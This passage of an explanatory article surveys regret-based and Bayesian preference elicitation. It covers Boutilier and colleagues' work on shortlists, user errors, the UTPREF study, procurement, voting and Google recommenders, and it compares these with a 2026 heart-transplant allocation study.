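| Pair | Regret as a shortlist | Highest minimax regret after the answer |
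|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 3 | 2 |
| B and C | 6 | 2 |

A pair never does worse as a question than as a shortlist, because the system can always recommend the item that the user names. Any question can also be turned into a shortlist by replacing each item with the option that the system would recommend if the user chose that item. For example, if the question is "A or C?" and the system would recommend A to a user who said A and B to one who said C, the new pair is A and B. The regret of this new shortlist can't exceed the old question's score, because the user can choose whichever recommendation she likes best. So no question can score better than the best shortlist, because replacing its items would then produce a shortlist better than the best one.

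The best shortlist may leave out the best single recommendation. In an example with five items, the lowest max regret for any single item is 0.5, and every pair that includes that item has a regret of at least 0.45. The best pair combines two items whose individual max regrets are 0.65 and 0.75, but its regret is only 0.07 because each item is excellent for the users whom the other suits badly.

The current-solution strategy would instead show the best single item and its witness. This pair is a nearly ideal question, which would leave at most 0.1 of regret compared with 0.07 for the best pair, but it is a poor shortlist, with a regret of 0.45. The replacement step turns it into the best pair. Viappiani and Boutilier repeat this step until the shortlist stops improving, a method they call query iteration. It doesn't always find the best shortlist, but an exact search for pairs from a database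 of 187 rental properties took about 19 times as long.

In simulations on that database with three options per question, the system needed about 35 questions on average to prove that it had found the best property. With five options, it needed about 20. When it instead showed the three properties with the lowest individual max regrets, it needed about 50.

The regret version of the theorem assumes that the user always picks her true favourite. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, acknowledge that regret-based elicitation doesn't directly allow for wrong answers.

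In Bayesian elicitation, the result concerns expected utility instead of the worst case. It holds exactly if users make no mistakes. It also holds if each wrong item has the same small chance of being chosen, as long as the system may show fewer items than the maximum, because a longer list gives the user more chances to choose badly.

In a more realistic model, users make more mistakes when items are close in value. The best shortlist is then only nearly the best question, but the loss is limited because the most likely mistakes also lose the least value. If users in this model choose correctly 84 percent of the time between items worth 0.66 and 0.33, mistakes reduce the expected utility of any two-item shortlist by at most 0.056.

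### What does the user mean by "safe"?

All these methods assume that the user's preferences concern attributes in the catalogue. But a buyer may want a "safe" car, which could mean child restraints and airbags to a parent, and good brakes and roll bars to someone who drives fast. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010), in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, assumed that such a feature can be defined in terms of catalogue attributes, but that the user's definition is initially unknown. A car's utility is the value of its ordinary attributes plus a bonus if it meets that definition. The system keeps every definition and utility function consistent with the user's answers, and the adversary may choose one of each.

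To learn the definition, the system asks membership queries, such as whether the user considers a particular car safe. Learning the full definition before asking about anything else might waste effort. If her definition requires side airbags and no car in her price range has them, its other requirements don't matter.

Comparison queries also become harder to interpret. A user who prefers one car to another may like its ordinary attributes better, or may prefer it because she considers it safe. The system can ask whether she considers each car safe, which makes three questions instead of one. Or it can record what the preference would imply under each possible combination of safe and unsafe, which slows the calculations.

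The best of the proposed strategies splits the max regret of the current choice into a part due to the safety bonus and a part due to everything else. If the bonus contributes more, the system asks a membership query about the current choice or its witness, unless it already knows whether each is safe. In all other cases, it asks the user to compare the two.

In simulations with 20 yes-or-no attributes and about 2,100 available products, this strategy halved minimax regret in around 12 questions. True regret fell to about 2 percent of the initial minimax regret after 10 questions, and the system found the best product after about 30 on average. A strategy that favoured membership queries early did almost as well, as long as those queries also concerned the current choice or its witness. In a second set of simulations with longer definitions, strategies that used a standard method for learning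 the whole definition did significantly worse.

These experiments covered only definitions that list attributes a product must have or lack. The approach also requires a definition that can be written in terms of catalogue attributes, so it wouldn't help with a feature such as beauty. For such features, the researchers suggest collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's tastes from those of similar users.

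## How has the approach fared with users, in applications and against newer methods?

The simulated users had fixed preferences and never gave a wrong answer. Real people often have unsettled preferences and make mistakes. A student looking for her first flat may never have considered how much space she would give up for a shorter walk to class, and may change her mind as she answers. She may also misread a question or choose carelessly between two flats she likes about equally.

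A single wrong answer from a user can make the system's guarantee false. Suppose a user's true w is 0.4, so flat A is worth 4 to her and flat B is worth 6. If she says by mistake that she prefers A, the system rules out any w below 0.5, recommends A and reports a max regret of zero, when her actual regret is 2.

### Real users

Braziunas and Boutilier (2010), in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, studied 40 people using UTPREF, which helps students find rental accommodation. UTPREF keeps a partial model of each user's generalized additive utility function and recommends by minimax regret. They examined whether UTPREF led people to the best or nearly the best flat, and whether people understood and accepted the minimax regret criterion. They also tested whether questions that are valid in decision theory for this kind of utility function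 measure preferences more accurately.

Forty people searching only for flats are a small basis for general conclusions. Researchers also can't calculate these people's exact losses, as they can for simulated users whose utility functions they wrote themselves. The main standard available is each person's own opinion of the flats.

That opinion can depend on how the system asks the question. Boutilier's slides for a Toronto course, *2534 Lecture 3* (2014), describe an experiment in which business executives wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers before bidding for wine and chocolate. Those with numbers above 50 bid 60 to 120 percent more than the rest. A bound query also shows the user a number, which could influence her answer in the same way.

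Another problem with standard gambles is that they rely on people weighing outcomes by their stated probabilities. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, a University of Waterloo thesis, argues that the standard elicitation process can be incompatible with cumulative prospect theory, a model that better fits how people choose under risk. In that model, people act as if some probabilities were higher or lower than they are.

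Suppose a user with w = 0.45 treats a 50 percent chance as if it were 42 percent. The system offers her flat A or an even chance of a flat worth 10 and a flat worth 0. She values the lottery at 4.2 and A at 4.5, so she picks A. The system concludes that A is worth more than 5 and recommends it, although flat B is worth 5.5 to her. Asking again wouldn't help, because she would give the same answer. Asking her to compare two actual flats avoids this particular error, since no probabilities are involved.

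The heart-transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues gives some idea of how often answers conflict with a fitted utility function. The researchers learned a linear function for each of 26 people, then asked everyone to compare ten more random pairs of outcomes. They counted an answer as a match if the chosen outcome scored no more than a set margin below the other, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Margin | Matching answers | Matching answers, leaving out "too close to call" |
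|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

Some of the mismatches may arise because a person's preferences aren't linear or the learned weights are slightly off, rather than from mistakes. But if 6.4 percent of definite answers were wrong by more than 0.1, and mistakes were independent, a system that tolerated smaller errors would still exclude the user's true utility function in nearly three out of four sessions of 20 questions.

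The system can easily allow for small errors in a user's answers. When she says she prefers A to B, it concludes only that A is worth no less than B minus a tolerance. In the first example, where the user picked A by mistake, a tolerance of 2 means that w could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. The system still recommends A but now reports a max regret of 2, which is exactly what she loses. The guarantee is weaker, but it holds as long as no error exceeds the tolerance.

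### Servers, suppliers and voters

Most of these difficulties disappear when a program answers the questions. Boutilier, Das and colleagues applied minimax regret to a data centre in *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation* (2003). This collaboration with IBM researchers continued in 2005. A central program divides server capacity among several workload managers to maximise total revenue. Each manager serves its own customers under contracts that pay according to response time.

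A workload manager may need to run an optimisation and a simulation to work out its revenue at one level of capacity, so computing its whole utility function takes too much computation. The central program therefore requests the revenue at a few selected levels and bounds the rest by assuming that extra capacity never reduces revenue. For example, if the manager would earn 10 with 20 percent of the servers and 30 with 60 percent, it would earn between 10 and 30 with 40 percent.

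In the worst case, where revenue jumps suddenly at some critical level of capacity, no finite number of questions is certain to bring minimax regret below half of what the highest-earning workload manager could make. The simulated contracts were less extreme. The central program queried capacity levels near its current choice or the witness, and regret fell roughly exponentially in sample runs with three and four workload managers. The main obstacle was computation, which became prohibitive beyond about 15 questions per manager when there were more than four managers.

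Procurement auctions involve human preferences in a form that suits the method. Besides a low total price, a company that buys from several suppliers may want good quality, punctual delivery, or not too much business going to one supplier. Boutilier's slides describe a buyer whose cheapest set of bids costs $57,500 but gives too much work to a supplier called Joe. She limits Joe's share, reruns the optimisation and gets a cost of $62,000. Buyers often repeated this process hundreds of times because they found it hard to say what a one-point cut in a supplier's share was worth.

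In 2004, Boutilier worked with Tuomas Sandholm and R. Shields on using minimax regret for this problem. Suppose one option costs $4,500 more than the other but cuts Joe's share by 20 percentage points, and the buyer is known only to value each point at between $100 and $300. If she takes the cheaper option, she could lose at most 20 × $300 − $4,500 = $1,500 compared with the other. If she takes the more expensive one, she could lose up to $4,500 − 20 × $100 = $2,500. Minimax regret therefore selects the cheaper option and guarantees that her loss won't exceed $1,500, the kind of guarantee some procurement clients had asked for. Asking whether she would pay $225 a point would settle the choice.

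In 2011, Boutilier and Tyler Lu extended the approach to elections where voters have ranked only some of the candidates. The uncertainty is in how each voter would complete her ranking, and regret is the gap in score between the chosen candidate and the true winner. Suppose four members of a ten-person committee vote for X, three vote for Y and three haven't voted. Choosing X could be wrong by up to two votes, and choosing Y by up to four. If one more person votes for X, the maximum regret of choosing X falls to zero, so nobody needs to ask the last two. Under more complicated voting rules, finding the worst completion of the rankings can be computationally intractable.

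Lu (2015) argued in *Group Decision Making with Partial Preferences* that some well-studied voting rules see little use partly because giving full preferences is a burden.

Lu and Boutilier founded Granata Decision Systems in 2012. According to the University of Toronto's *UTEST program bends career road for Granata Decision Systems’ founders* (2015), both had joined Google, and the company's product provided real-time optimisation and scenario analysis for large marketing problems and group decisions. Neither that article nor Monier-Williams's *Computer science startup makes exciting step up* (2015) mentions regret or preference elicitation. The founders' research makes a connection to minimax regret plausible, but there is no evidence that Granata's customers used the method.

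### Bayesian elicitation at Google

At Google, Boutilier turned to services with far larger catalogues. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, chose questions by their expected value of information, which is the amount by which the answer should improve the recommendation on average:

EVOI(q) = Σ P(r) × EU\*(after answer r) − EU\*(now)

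EU\* is the expected utility of the best recommendation, and the sum covers every possible answer r. If every w from 0.3 to 1 is equally likely, the best of the three flats to recommend is A, with an expected utility of 6.5. Asking "A or B?" raises the expected utility to about 7.07, so the question is worth 0.57. Asking whether w is above 0.65 is worth only 0.25.

A service with millions of users can estimate a prior from their past behaviour, which weakens one of the main arguments for minimax regret. Such services also often describe films or books by numbers that an algorithm has learned from people's choices. These numbers may not correspond to anything users recognise, so the system can't easily ask them for bounds on how much each one matters.

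A Bayesian system can also allow for mistakes directly. Vendrov and colleagues assumed that a user picks item x with probability proportional to e^(u(x)/τ), where a higher τ means more random choices. If τ is 2, a user who values B at 6 and A at 4 picks B 73 percent of the time. When she picks A, the system lowers the probability it assigns to w = 0.4 but doesn't rule it out, so later answers can correct the error.

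Large catalogues make the calculation harder, however. A million books form about 500 billion pairs, and evaluating even one pair exactly means checking which book to recommend after each answer. Vendrov and colleagues avoided the search through pairs:

1. Draw a sample of utility functions from the current distribution.
2. Start with two imaginary books and gradually change their attributes to increase the value of asking the user to compare them.
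3. For each possible answer, find the real book that the system would then recommend, and ask the user to compare those books instead.

The method's last step is the replacement step from query iteration. With a million books, 500 sampled utility functions and five books per question, one version of the method took about 3 seconds to find a question, while a method that adds books to the question one at a time took nearly 18. On a set of 1,682 films, six comparisons of two films cut the average loss to about a tenth of its starting level. Several older methods did as well, and a simple rule that compared the favourite films of randomly drawn users needed only five comparisons to achieve the same reduction.

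In a test on 200,000 books, the new method did worse than some older ones when it started from a poor pair of imaginary books, but was competitive with a better start. All of these users were simulated, and the losses are averages, so they don't guarantee a limit on any individual user's loss.

Boutilier's more recent papers move further from minimax regret, and none of the 2025 and 2026 abstracts on the Google Research page mentions it. In one 2025 project, a simulator writes conversations about users' preferences and a language model makes them sound natural, to provide training data for recommendation systems. In another project, a system suggests ways to expand a user's prompt for an image generator and learns from the user's choices. The realism of simulated users remains a concern, and a 2026 dataset of human shopping conversations with AI is designed to test it.

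Language models may also help with the first few questions, when a Bayesian system has little information about the user. Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026), in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, worked on rental housing, as the UTPREF study had. In their system, a language model interviews each user to produce a personal prior, which pairwise comparisons then refine. Designers can therefore obtain a prior without records of the user's earlier choices, but a misleading interview could still make that prior inaccurate.

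### Learning the whole utility function

Sandholm, Boutilier's co-author on procurement auctions, returned to elicitation in 2026 with a different goal. He and his colleagues on the heart-transplant study wanted utility functions that could be averaged across people and used to design allocation policies. Their method, like minimax regret, first keeps every set of weights consistent with a person's answers. It chooses questions that cut through the middle of the remaining sets. If the weights are still too uncertain after 30 questions, a second phase asks the person to rank small samples of possible outcomes and discards other outcomes that must be worse. The method has a limit on the expected number of questions.

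Zilberstein and colleagues compared several methods in simulations with six objectives and 20 random sets of weights for each level of accuracy. Their own method needed fewer questions than minimax regret, and about as many as a recent method based on binary search. But they measured success by how closely each method recovered the weights, which minimax regret wasn't designed to do.

To make the comparison possible, they calculated regret over every hypothetical outcome instead of a list of real options. If û is the estimated set of weights and u is any set still possible, both scaled to length 1, then

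max regret of û = ½ × max ‖û − u‖²

where ‖û − u‖ is the distance between them. An error of at most 0.05 in the weights, the accuracy they used with real people, therefore requires max regret of at most 0.00125, when the best possible outcome is worth 1. A system willing to lose 2 percent could stop at an error of 0.2. The simulations show that minimax regret is a slower way to learn a whole utility function, but they don't show that it is slower at finding one good option.

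Zilberstein and colleagues object that low regret on one set of options may not carry over to another, as happened when flat D came on the market. But the regret approach was designed to make one good decision, and the system can ask another question if the options change. Suppose a user has said she prefers A to B, which leaves A with a max regret of zero among the three flats. If a flat with 7 for both closeness and space comes on the market, A's max regret rises to 2, but asking her to compare A with the new flat settles the choice. That works for a single flat-hunter, but it would be impractical to call back 26 people whenever the supply of donor hearts changed.

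The researchers also added random errors to the simulated answers. The method based on binary search lost the most accuracy, while theirs had about 30 percent less error. With errors of up to 0.1 in the utilities being compared, the error in their learned weights stayed below 0.35. By the formula above, an error of 0.35 reduces utility by at most about 6 percent of the best hypothetical outcome's utility. Noisy answers may therefore still support a good decision, even if they don't reveal someone's exact weights.

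The 26 real participants who finished answered between 17 and 74 questions each. Another 22 gave up, after an average of 8.3 questions. A regret-based system that chose for each person separately could at least have given those 22 a recommendation and a limit on their loss. Those who finished came from academic communities, and 14 of them had doctorates, so patients and the general public might be less willing to answer such questions.

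Thirteen participants also explained some of their choices in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues gave these explanations and the earlier answers to three language models, including gpt-6-luna, and asked them to predict the person's later answers. The best of the three predicted 73.1 percent correctly, or 79.2 percent when it also received the person's learned linear utility function. The linear functions alone predicted 82.3 percent. That is only four more answers out of 130 than the 79.2 percent result, but adding the explanations did not measurably improve on the linear functions.

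The researchers then optimised an allocation policy for the participants' average utility function. In a simulation using 2019 data, it achieved 95 percent of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 percent for the current US policy. But a policy that always chose the patient with the most predicted life years to gain, ignoring the other five objectives, reached 92 percent. Knowing only that participants gave life years the greatest weight on average would therefore have secured about nine-tenths of the improvement. This largely fits Boutilier and colleagues' argument that a small part of the utility function is often enough for a good decision.
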